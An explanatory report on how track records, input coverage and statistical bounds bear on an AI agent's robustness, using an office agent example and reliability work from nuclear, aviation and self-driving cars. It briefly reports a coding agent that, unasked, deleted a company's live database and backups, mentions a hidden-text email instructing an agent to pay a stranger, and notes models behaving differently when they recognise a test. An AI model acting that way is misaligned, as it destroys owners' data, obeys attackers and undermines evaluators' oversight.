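# Using track records and input coverage to judge whether an AI system is robust

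## Track records, test results and the inputs behind them

An AI system's track record is the log of its successes and failures in real use, with the inputs on which they occurred. Companies, regulators and users look at track records and test scores when they decide how much a system may do before a person has to check its work. Both the number of successes and the kind of input matter to that decision, because a system can succeed thousands of times on familiar inputs and fail on the first unfamiliar one.

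Suppose an office uses an AI agent, a language model with tools that let it search files, write to a database and send money. The agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure, and its owner asks whether it may now make payments and delete files without human review. The mix of logged tasks differed from the mix in real use, where 90% of the office's tasks are routine lookups and drafts, 9% are edits to shared records, and 1% are irreversible actions such as payments and deletions.

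| Kind of task | Share of real use | Tasks in the log | Tasks to expect in 3,000 from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine lookups and drafts | 90% | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| Edits to shared records | 9% | 100 | 270 |
| Irreversible actions | 1% | 0 | 30 |

The percentages are the office's real input distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Each row is a stratum (plural strata), a class of inputs that the owner counts separately. A representative sample contains each kind of input about as often as real use does, so 3,000 tasks should include about thirty irreversible actions. The log has none. If each task independently had a 1% chance of being irreversible, a run of 3,000 would include none less than once in ten trillion tries, so bad luck does not explain their absence. Most likely, a cautious owner kept those tasks from the agent and made the payments by hand.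 That was sensible, but it means the log has no evidence of how the agent handles irreversible actions, which is what the owner now wants to know.

Coverage is the share of the real input distribution, or of a list of relevant situations, that tests or use have exercised. The log covers two of the three strata on the list. It covers 99% of real use by frequency, at least in the crude sense that it contains some tasks of the kinds that make up that 99%. Although 99% is high, the missing 1% consists entirely of payments and deletions.

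The failure rate is the probability that the system fails on one input drawn from a stated distribution. The words "from a stated distribution" are easy to skip over, but the number means nothing without them. For this office:

failure rate in real use = 0.90 × (rate on routine tasks) + 0.09 × (rate on edits) + 0.01 × (rate on irreversible actions)

Suppose the agent never fails on routine tasks or edits but botches one irreversible action in ten. Irreversible actions make up 1% of tasks in real use, so its failure rate there is 0.01 × 0.10, or one task in a thousand. The log contains no irreversible actions, so the owner would see 3,000 clean results even if the agent botched every payment.

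Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They also listed several units for counting failures (per hour, per demand, per mission) and treated the choice among them as a matter of judgment. An AI agent's owner has the same choice. One task may involve dozens of tool calls, so an agent's failure rate per task can differ widely from its failure rate per call.

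### Average reliability and robustness

Average reliability is the success rate over the real input distribution. Robustness also requires acceptable behaviour on rare, shifted or hostile inputs. In the office, a rare input might be a refund in a foreign currency, a shifted one an invoice from a supplier that has just changed its layout, and a hostile one an email with hidden text instructing the agent to pay a stranger. Such inputs may make up only a fraction of a percent of the work, so an agent could mishandle them all and still have a very high average success rate.

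An AI system's behaviour can be "acceptable" even when it doesn't complete its task. An agent that stops and asks a person about an unreadable invoice has not finished the job, but it has done no damage. NIST, the US standards agency, builds this into its account of robustness, which covers unanticipated uses and includes minimising potential harm to people when a system operates in an unexpected setting. The EU's AI Act also treats accuracy and robustness separately. Under the European Commission's *Article 15* text, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of each.

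In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure robustness by running an agent on a set of tasks, then running it again after a change that ought not to matter, such as a tool that times out, a database that returns its fields in another order, or a reworded instruction ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"). Robustness is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. They also measure consistency, because two agents with the same average can fail in different ways. Suppose one agent succeeds nine times in ten on every task, and another always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten. Both score 90% for accuracy, but the first gets 0.64 for consistency and the second gets 1. Users can learn which ten tasks not to give the second agent, whereas the first could fail on any task. Across 15 models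 and two sets of test tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They did not test deliberate attacks, so they use "robustness" more narrowly than this report does.

Success on one input can be weak evidence of success on similar inputs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Part of that drop is expected, because four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. The researchers deliberately built the exam from questions that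 at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it is good for finding weak spots, but its scores don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use.

A high-stakes action is one whose failure would do serious harm or could not be undone. Such actions are a small part of what agents do today. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, close to the 1% in the office example. The category is broad, since Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, and a wrong email usually requires no more than an apology. Anthropic also warned that reassuring averages can hide the riskiest uses.

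A case from April 2026 shows how bad a rare failure can be and exposes a weakness in the office's table. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, a coding agent was working in a test environment on what the founder of the software company PocketOS called a routine task when it hit a problem with login credentials. It responded by deleting, in nine seconds, a storage volume that held the company's live customer database and latest backups. The newest copy the company could find elsewhere was three months old, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

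Nobody had asked for a deletion, so an owner who sorted tasks by what the user requested would have filed this one under "routine". The strata therefore have to reflect what the agent can do during a task as well as what people ask of it. If the agent could delete files throughout the period covered by the office's log, the log provides some evidence, because 2,900 routine tasks passed without an unrequested deletion. If it couldn't, those tasks provide no evidence about how it would use the power to delete, which the owner is now proposing to grant.

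### Three questions in one request

The owner has run together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

A statistician can use the 2,900 successes on routine tasks and 100 on edits to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate for each kind of task, on inputs like those already seen. One shortcut for this is called the rule of three. The bound for edits will be much looser because the log contains so few of them.

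To judge how closely the logged inputs resemble future ones, the owner has to know what work is coming, who sends it, and whether next year's invoices will look like this year's. Counting entries in the log can't show this. The log contains no payments, so future payments can't be compared with anything in it. An agent that has read thousands of documents correctly for drafts will probably read an invoice correctly before paying it. But a payment also involves choosing the account, noticing a duplicate and recognising a fraud, and the log contains no trial of any of these. The argument that the agent's skill will carry over to payments therefore rests on a belief about how the agent works, which somebody would have to test separately.

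How much review the remaining uncertainty warrants depends on how much harm an error would do and how much work it takes to check. A clumsy draft wastes a minute of its reader's time, so the office can tolerate quite a few. A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. In this office, checking takes little work where the stakes are highest, because a person who approved every irreversible action would give only about thirty approvals in 3,000 tasks. The owner could let the drafts go out unreviewed and keep human approval for payments.

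Completing 3,000 tasks without an error is strong evidence that an AI system handles familiar inputs reliably, but it doesn't show that the system can handle payments.

### Where the ideas come from, and why learned systems are harder

Statisticians were arguing over unrepresentative samples well before there were computers. Brewer recounts in *The First Controversy* that Anders Kiaer, the founder of Norway's statistical office, proposed in 1895 that a sample could replace a full census if the investigator chose it carefully enough to mirror the whole population. His colleagues objected, with some justification, that "mirror" was a subjective standard.

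The test came when two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, had to choose a sample of the 1921 census returns to keep before the office destroyed the rest. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample matched the national averages for seven characteristics. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) found that those seven averages agreed well, but the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly, and the spread of values agreed even less, even for the chosen seven. He concluded that "representative" should describe a method of drawing a sample, and that a method is representative if it lets the statistician say how accurate the results are, whatever the unknown properties of the population. Random selection meets that standard, unlike hand-picking, and Neyman recommended stratified sampling, which divides the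 population into groups and draws at random within each.

The office could easily repeat the Italian mistake. If an owner added thirty convenient payments to the log, the bottom row of the table would show the right number. But if all thirty went to the same long-standing supplier, the match would be very weak evidence of robustness.

Software reliability engineers call the real input distribution an operational profile. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines it as a complete set of a system's operations with their probabilities. Its examples, from a call-forwarding product, include entering a phone number, processing a fax call and auditing part of the number database. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that predictions from test results hold only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in operation.

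The practice of setting a tolerable failure rate according to the damage a failure would do comes from safety certification. The best-known limit, for civil airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini estimate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

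Resemblance was already hard to judge for conventional software. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes can be confident that it will hold nine. Engineers can't make the same inference about software, because a tiny difference in input can send a program down a different path, and failures come from particular combinations of events that nobody thought to try. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

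Engineers can list the operations of a phone service, but no such list exists for a language model, which accepts any text. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) offered a substitute for systems that sort inputs into categories. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each cell, and weight the cells by how often real use falls into them. They demonstrated the method on simplified case studies, and it is much less clear how to divide the space of all the emails an office might receive.

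*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, names three problems with testing learned systems: test suites are often too narrow, test writers choose prompts for difficulty rather than likeness to real use, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. Flight computers don't have this last problem, known as evaluation awareness. Because of it, even a test that perfectly copies the real mix of tasks may mislead if something about the setting reveals that it is a test.

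The mix of inputs also changes over time. The number of people using Anthropic's coding agent doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and over the same weeks its longest stretches of unattended work grew somewhat shorter. Anthropic guessed that the new users had brought different work, and that people back from their holidays had moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at their jobs. If so, a log from December was already a poor guide to the work the agent was given in February.

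## What a run of successes proves when the inputs are representative

Suppose the office's owner had let the agent do everything from the start. The log of 3,000 successful tasks would then match real use, with 2,700 routine tasks, 270 edits and 30 irreversible actions. Suppose also that nobody changed the agent during that time, that the outcome of one task doesn't affect the next, and that somebody would have noticed any failure. Real logs are never this good, so the owner can conclude about as much here as anyone could from 3,000 successes alone.

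### From a clean run to a failure rate

If the agent fails on a fraction p of tasks, it has a chance of 1 − p of getting through one task and (1 − p)^n of getting through n in a row. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms turns the first equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They stated it for groups of more than 30 patients and credited it to Hanley, who wrote "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" with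 Lippman-Hand in 1983.

The bound is 0.1%, or one failure in a thousand, for the whole log of 3,000 tasks, but 9.5% for the thirty irreversible actions alone. An agent that failed on one payment in ten would still complete thirty without a failure about 4% of the time, so even a perfectly representative log gives the owner fairly little information about payments.

Adding up separate bounds for each stratum gives too high an overall bound, because it treats every stratum as being as bad as the data allow at the same time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three on this point, finding that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism beyond the stated 5%. In the office, the bound for each of the three kinds of task, weighted by its share of real use, is about 0.1%. Together they add up to 0.3%, which is three times the bound from the log as a whole.

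An upper bound on the failure rate is pessimistic, so an owner who wants to plan for mistakes needs an expected rate. Laplace's rule of succession gives an expected failure rate of 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. The rule treats every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the run, then averages these rates, weighting each by (1 − p)^n, the probability of n straight successes at that rate.

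| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Laplace's mean failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 3.1% |
| 270 | 1.10% | 1.11% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.033% |

With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a failure rate of one half, which hardly anyone would believe of an agent they were about to try out. The "equally likely" starting point is therefore an assumption. Statisticians also use another neutral starting point, the Jeffreys prior, which gives about half of Laplace's figure after a clean run (1.6% instead of 3.1% for the thirty payments). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the same criticism of supposedly neutral priors in general, that they can lead to conflicting conclusions when the data contain no failures.

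### A reactor test, and what to do after a failure

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a case in which both sides agreed to most of the favourable assumptions in advance. A utility company wanted to show its regulator that a nuclear reactor's shutdown software would fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. Both sides accepted that the company's simulator could produce demands typical of real operation, and that they could correctly judge whether the software had handled each one. Independence between demands was also plausible, since real demands would come far apart and the system would restart between them.

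The target was 99% confidence, so the equation becomes 0.999^n = 0.01, which gives 4,603 demands without a failure. The company rounded this up to a test of 5,000. A Bayesian who starts from Laplace's assumption needs 4,602, so the choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods makes no practical difference here.

Suppose the software fails once during the test. Statistically, it could still pass if the test were extended to 6,636 demands in total with no second failure. But no regulator would license a reactor system with a known fault, so the engineers would fix the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright considered a proposal to repeat the original test on the repaired software. The proposal is strict in giving no credit for earlier successes, but it also disregards the failure. Software that repeats the same test often enough will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything.

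Their alternative still counts the failure against the software after it is repaired. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 without failing. If it came on the first, the figure is 6,634. If it came on the 4,602nd, when the test was almost over, the figure is only 2,033, because the earlier successes also count. The calculation doesn't allow for a repair that introduces a new fault. An office that rewrites its agent's instructions after each mistake and restarts the count at zero is using the lenient version of the test.

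Littlewood and Wright also warned against treating 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand as near-certainty. In the Bayesian reading, a 1% chance remains that the rate is higher, and the bound does not indicate how much higher. They thought it more useful to ask how likely the system is to handle its next year of demands without failing.

### The chance that a clean run continues

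Littlewood and Strigini had already answered this for a system that runs continuously. Suppose it has run for a time t without failing, and its failures arrive at some constant but unknown rate λ. The chance of a clean run of length t is e^(−λt), and the chance of a clean run of length t + x is e^(−λ(t+x)). An observer with almost no prior knowledge can give every value of λ equal weight and add up both chances over all of them. The first total is 1/t and the second is 1/(t + x). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving a further x, given the clean run so far:

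chance of a further x without failure = t/(t + x)

An observer who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failure should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, the chance of another 1,000 is one half.

The same reasoning works, with a negligible correction, if we count tasks instead of hours. After 3,000 clean tasks, the office has about an even chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean. For a 95% chance of no failure, x has to be one nineteenth of t, or about 158 tasks. This looks much worse than "99.9% reliable", though both figures come from the same log, because a failure rate of one in several thousand is low for a single task but quite high over a year of tasks.

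The test time required grows with the reliability target, so testing cannot practically establish very high targets. An observer with no prior belief who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first see a billion failure-free hours, which would take a single machine more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also did the calculation with a prior belief. To reach even odds of a million failure-free hours after a test of only a thousand, an observer essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

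### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the zero-failure bound to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The report treats each mile as a trial, with R as the chance of completing it without a death, and gives the confidence after n miles without a death as C = 1 − R^n. At 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is about 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

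Such a run would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the testers would need about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. More common failures, such as injuries, take far fewer miles to study. A few million miles without an injury would show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

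Much of the argument over these figures concerns who bears the risk while the evidence comes in. In a system-safety mailing list exchange reproduced in Chambers's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Derek Jones asked why anyone would assume just 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place, and that a developer can't use the miles from a mass fleet to answer that. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), letting the cars onto the roads sooner might save more lives overall, but a bad crash by an unready car could turn the public against the whole industry.

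Strigini conceded that the assumption of an unchanging car on unchanging roads is normally false. He still thought the calculation useful, because evidence that can't support a claim under the best possible conditions can't support it under real ones. Likewise, 3,000 tasks without an error can't prove that a company's agent errs less than once in a million tasks, even if the agent and the kinds of tasks it gets never change.

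### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses nothing about the car except its mileage. But engineers have run simulations and checked the safety equipment before a car reaches a public road, and this gives them some confidence in it. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include that confidence, but only if the assessor supplies a full prior, meaning a probability for every range of failure rates. Few people could defend such a prior in detail, and when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion may depend on details that the assessor more or less made up.

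In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior they can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to RAND's problem.

1. The assessor writes down a limited belief. In their example it is 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. One source of such confidence might be a simple backup system, separate from the machine-learned parts, that engineers have checked thoroughly and that can bring the car to a safe stop.
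2. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The 90% could sit anywhere at or below the target rate, and the other 10% anywhere above it.
3. The assessor looks for the prior that gives the least support to the claim, here that the car is no deadlier than a human driver. It puts the whole 90% exactly at the target, since a car safer than that would be even likelier to drive cleanly. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate, since clean miles have the most trouble exposing a car that is only slightly too dangerous.
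4. The assessor updates this worst prior on the clean miles with Bayes' theorem. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The driving therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each clean mile multiplies them by a tiny amount, and it takes 69 million miles to get there.

The prior belief cuts the requirement from RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million. One objection is that most of the final confidence then comes from the prior. The 69 million miles only raised the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and someone who began at 95% would need no test miles. A sceptic who began at 10% would need 476 million miles, and someone who began at 50% would need about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

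The objection is right about where the confidence comes from, and Strigini himself says in the mailing-list exchange that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Conservative Bayesian inference at least makes clear which prior belief the conclusion depends on, so people can argue about the backup system instead of the shape of a curve. It also limits what driving can prove. In this example, no number of clean miles would support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer than human drivers, because the assessor gave no grounds for believing it was safer than that.

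A confident prior can also make it harder to recover from a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a car must drive, with one death, to support a death rate of 4.12 per billion miles. An assessor who starts from Laplace's assumption needs 1.15 billion miles, while one who uses the conservative method with the 90% prior needs 3.88 billion. After a death, the worst case under that prior is that a safe car would almost never kill anyone, which makes the death strong evidence that this car isn't safe.

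*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to deliberate caution. It holds that assessors should be "candid" and use everything they know, because cautious upper bounds can backfire when someone uses them in a later prediction or decision. Users of the conservative method accept part of this. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, given particular evidence and a particular statistical model. If the question is whether the next thousand demands will be free of failures, the worst prior differs from the one in step 3. It puts some of the doubt at a middling failure rate, low enough that the system could plausibly have passed the test but high enough to make a failure likely in the next thousand demands. Zhao and colleagues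 warn that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one question to answer another will be too optimistic.

### A small doubt about the safety argument

So far, the assessor's doubt has concerned the car. It can also concern the argument for the car's safety, which might contain a missed hazard or a false assumption. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which careful safety assessments turned out to be badly wrong. They suggest including that possibility in the sum:

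chance of an accident ≤ (chance the argument is right × claimed rate) + (chance it is wrong × worst rate if wrong)

Suppose an argument supports a claim of one accident in a billion flights, we are 99% confident that the argument is sound, and the worst case if it isn't is one accident in a thousand flights. The overall bound is the sum of about one in a billion, for the case where the argument is sound, and 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, for the case where it isn't. That total is about 10,000 times worse than the claim. If engineers improved the design until the argument supported one accident in a trillion flights, the total would still be about one in 100,000, but halving the doubt about the argument would halve it.

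This makes the 90% prior look worse, but it also shows a more useful role for records of clean operation. A record can't confirm an accident rate of one in a billion in any reasonable time, but it can quickly rule out much higher rates. After 1,000 clean flights, a rate of one in ten is no longer credible. Bishop and colleagues give an example that starts with 80% confidence in a rate of one in 100,000. After 1,000 accident-free missions, the worst-case chance of an accident on the next one falls to about one in 10,000. This is one reason companies release risky systems in small numbers first.

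The figures in such a sum are partly guesses, and the worst rate is especially hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues would like companies and regulators to collect data on how often past safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. An office could do something similar on a small scale. If it is 95% sure that its spending limit would block any mistaken payment above £500, it should ask how much the agent could lose in the other 5% of cases.

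### Correlated trials

The rule of three assumes that every task is an independent trial. If the office's 270 edits came in 27 batches of ten nearly identical ones, the evidence would be closer to 27 trials than to 270, and the bound on the failure rate would rise from about 1% to about 10%. Failures can also cluster because one corrupts the system's internal state and causes the next, or because bad weather makes many consecutive miles difficult for a car.

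Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled an assessor who is unsure whether the trials are independent. The two unknowns in their model are the overall chance of failure and the chance that a trial fails if the one before it failed. If the two are equal, the trials are independent. If the second is higher, failures come in bursts, with long runs of successes between them.

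In one example, an assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and has to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the trials are independent, every test without a failure raises confidence. If the assessor suspects even slightly that failures come in bursts, confidence rises at first but starts to fall if the run of successes goes on long enough.

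Under the conservative method, a longer run of successes can weaken the case that a system is good. The method assumes that a good system fails exactly once in 100,000 demands, so even a good system would be very unlikely to produce several million successes in a row. Such a run would be unsurprising if the tests had all been easy or the checking procedure were broken, and in either case the system could be much worse than required. As the run grows, these explanations become more probable relative to the explanation that the system is good. After 100,000 clean tests, Salako and Zhao calculate a 99% upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 21,000 if the trials are certainly independent. With a 0.35% prior probability that the trials are positively correlated, the bound rises to one in ten.

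These results come from worst-case priors, and an assessor with more evidence can avoid them. If the system might contain no faults, further successes no longer reduce confidence, because a perfect system would produce them forever. Having no faults may be a reasonable hope for a small shutdown program, but Salako and Zhao don't expect it of driving software that depends on machine learning. A few isolated failures can also help by showing that the tests can produce a failure and the checkers can spot one, although the assessor then needs many more successes to make up for them. An easier remedy for the office is to vary the tasks and slip some known errors into the review pile.

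### Unnoticed failures

In the reactor test, both sides agreed that they could tell a correct response from an incorrect one. An office usually can't be so sure. If its staff notice only half of the agent's errors, and notice them at random, a clean log of n tasks bounds the rate of noticed errors at 3/n, so the bound on all errors is 6/n. If they notice one in ten, the bound is 30/n, which for 3,000 clean tasks is 1% instead of 0.1%. A clean log gives no bound on errors that nobody would notice, such as a wrong figure in a report that nobody checks.

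Some outcomes are hard to judge even with careful logging. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car's plan and brake. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually with a simulation that may be wrong. The same problem arises when an office reviewer stops a payment that might have been fine.

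### Logs that omit the type of failure

The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger, or by missing a danger and letting the car carry on. Many logs record only that a failure happened, not which kind. Salako and Muhammad asked how much this missing detail matters to an assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference and starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets a very strict target.

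Until the first failure, the assessor needs the same number of clean decisions with a detailed log as with a coarse one. After a failure, the number of further successes needed to restore 95% confidence depends on the log. In one comparison, where the failure follows a clean run of about 900 billion decisions, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more successes with the detailed log and about a thousandth as many with the coarse log. The assessor with less information therefore regains confidence much sooner, even though the method is designed to be cautious.

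The reason is that the two assessors can assume different worst cases. With a detailed log, the assessor can suppose that a good monitor would almost never brake needlessly, so one needless stop counts heavily against the monitor being good. With a coarse log, the assessor sees only "one failure", which a good monitor could have produced through either type of error. The gap can even be infinite. If the assessor has no evidence that a good monitor would ever make a particular type of error, one such error reduces worst-case confidence to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it.

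The numbers come from invented logs and extremely strict targets, so an office shouldn't plan around trillions of decisions. The direction of the error matters more, because missing information made a cautious method less cautious, and an assessor would expect the opposite. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest. An office can avoid the problem more easily by recording, each time its agent gets a payment wrong, whether it paid something it should have refused or refused something it should have paid.

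## What a record proves when future inputs or the system itself differ

The office's actual log is not a representative sample. It has 2,900 routine tasks, 100 edits and no irreversible actions, so it measures a different weighted sum from the one that matters in real use:

failure rate in the log's mix = 0.967 × (rate on routine tasks) + 0.033 × (rate on edits) + 0 × (rate on irreversible actions)

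In real use the weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, with payments the smallest. An agent that failed every payment but no other task would have a failure rate of zero under the log's weights and 1% in real use. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1%, but that bound applies only to the failure rate under the log's weights.

To bound the real sum, the owner can bound each stratum separately and then apply the real weights. The total relies on the bounds for both tested strata being right, so the owner allows each a 2.5% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. This raises the shortcut from 3/n to about 3.7/n.

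| Kind of task | Share of real use | Clean tasks in the log | Bound on failure rate | Share × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine lookups and drafts | 90% | 2,900 | 0.13% | 0.115% |
| Edits to shared records | 9% | 100 | 3.7% | 0.333% |
| Irreversible actions | 1% | 0 | 100% | 1.000% |
| All tasks | 100% | 3,000 | | about 1.45% |

The result is more than fourteen times the naive bound. One percentage point of it comes from irreversible actions, for which the log doesn't rule out any failure rate.

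As with a representative log, adding up separate bounds is too pessimistic. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a tighter method for nuclear protection systems, which have to respond to several classes of incident. They multiply each class's failure rate by its number of tests and add up the products. If no test fails, that total is at most about 3, with 95% confidence. In the worst case within that limit, the failures are concentrated in the class with the fewest tests relative to how often it occurs in real use.

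In the office, the log has no tests of irreversible actions, so failures on them use none of the allowance. In the worst case, the agent therefore fails every one, which adds 1%. The whole allowance then goes to edits, which allows a failure rate of 3/100 on them and adds another 0.27%. The joint bound is 1.27%.

Thirty clean irreversible actions would lower the bound to 0.27%, and another 170 clean edits would lower it to 0.1%. But the bound for payments alone, which is the relevant one for decisions about payments, would still be about 10%.

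### Bounds for a different mix of inputs

If every stratum has at least some tests, there is a simple general rule. Bishop, in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, a mailing-list discussion, gives it as:

failure rate in use ≤ (largest ratio of real frequency to test frequency) × (failure rate in testing)

Each term in the real sum is the matching term in the test sum multiplied by that stratum's ratio, so the real sum is at most the test sum multiplied by the largest ratio. Of the two strata in the office's log, edits have the larger ratio, 2.7, so the 0.1% bound becomes 0.27%.

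Bishop and Povyakalo also interpret the ratio as the factor by which the record shrinks. Dividing 3,000 by 2.7 gives 1,111, and a representative sample of 1,111 tasks would contain 100 edits, the same number as the log, but only 1,000 routine tasks. The log's other 1,900 routine successes don't lower the bound.

The penalty can be much larger. In one of their examples, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If real use matches the tests, the 95% bound is 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, it is 51 times as common as in the tests, and the bound rises to 5.1%, or 4.0% by an exact calculation. An older published formula gives about 0.2%, a twentieth of the exact figure. Rare classes cause the most trouble because a small absolute error in their estimated frequency can be a huge relative error.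 If engineers expect an event once in a million demands and it occurs once in 10,000, the bound can become a hundred times worse.

Engineers can apply similar reasoning to the paths through a program's code. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, considers a program with two equally long branches, where 99% of test runs go down one branch and 1% down the other. If real use splits evenly, the bound on the failure rate rises 17-fold. If the tests had split evenly, no later change in the split would raise the bound, assuming every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. Real programs have loops and shared subroutines, which make an even split hard to arrange. A language model doesn't have a separate branch of code for each kind of task, so it isn't obvious what to count when applying the method.

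Another general bound adds a penalty instead of multiplying by one:

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. In the office example, that set is the routine tasks, which make up 96.7% of the log and 90% of real use. The distance is therefore 6.7 percentage points, and the bound is 6.8%. This bound is much worse than 1.27% because it does not use the agent's results in each stratum. A longer log with the same mix could not lower the bound below 6.7%.

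*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of this bound for classifiers, using the example of a spam filter trained on someone's work email and then used on their personal email. Its distance is twice the one above, and its bound adds a term for cases where the correct answer itself has changed. In the office, a new rule might require two signatures on large payments, and an agent that handled those payments as before would now be wrong.

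Redko and colleagues note that nobody can estimate this distance from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic because it allows a classifier's errors to fall anywhere, including in patterns the classifier could never produce. A refined distance counts only the differences that a chosen family of classifiers can detect. To measure it, an analyst trains a classifier from that family to tell old inputs from new ones. If it can't distinguish December's invoices from February's, the two sets are close by this measure. The refined bound still includes a term for how well any single classifier could do on both sets, which an analyst can't estimate without checked results from the new inputs.

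### Importance weighting

An owner may want a best estimate of the failure rate in real use rather than a worst-case bound. Importance weighting gives one by multiplying each logged outcome by its stratum's frequency in real use divided by that stratum's frequency in the log. In the office's log, each edit counts as 2.7 tasks and each routine task as 0.93. If two of the 100 edits had failed, the raw failure rate would be 2/3,000, or 0.07%, and the weighted rate would be 0.18%. If the log contains no failures, the weighted rate is zero whatever the weights, so the owner still needs a bound.

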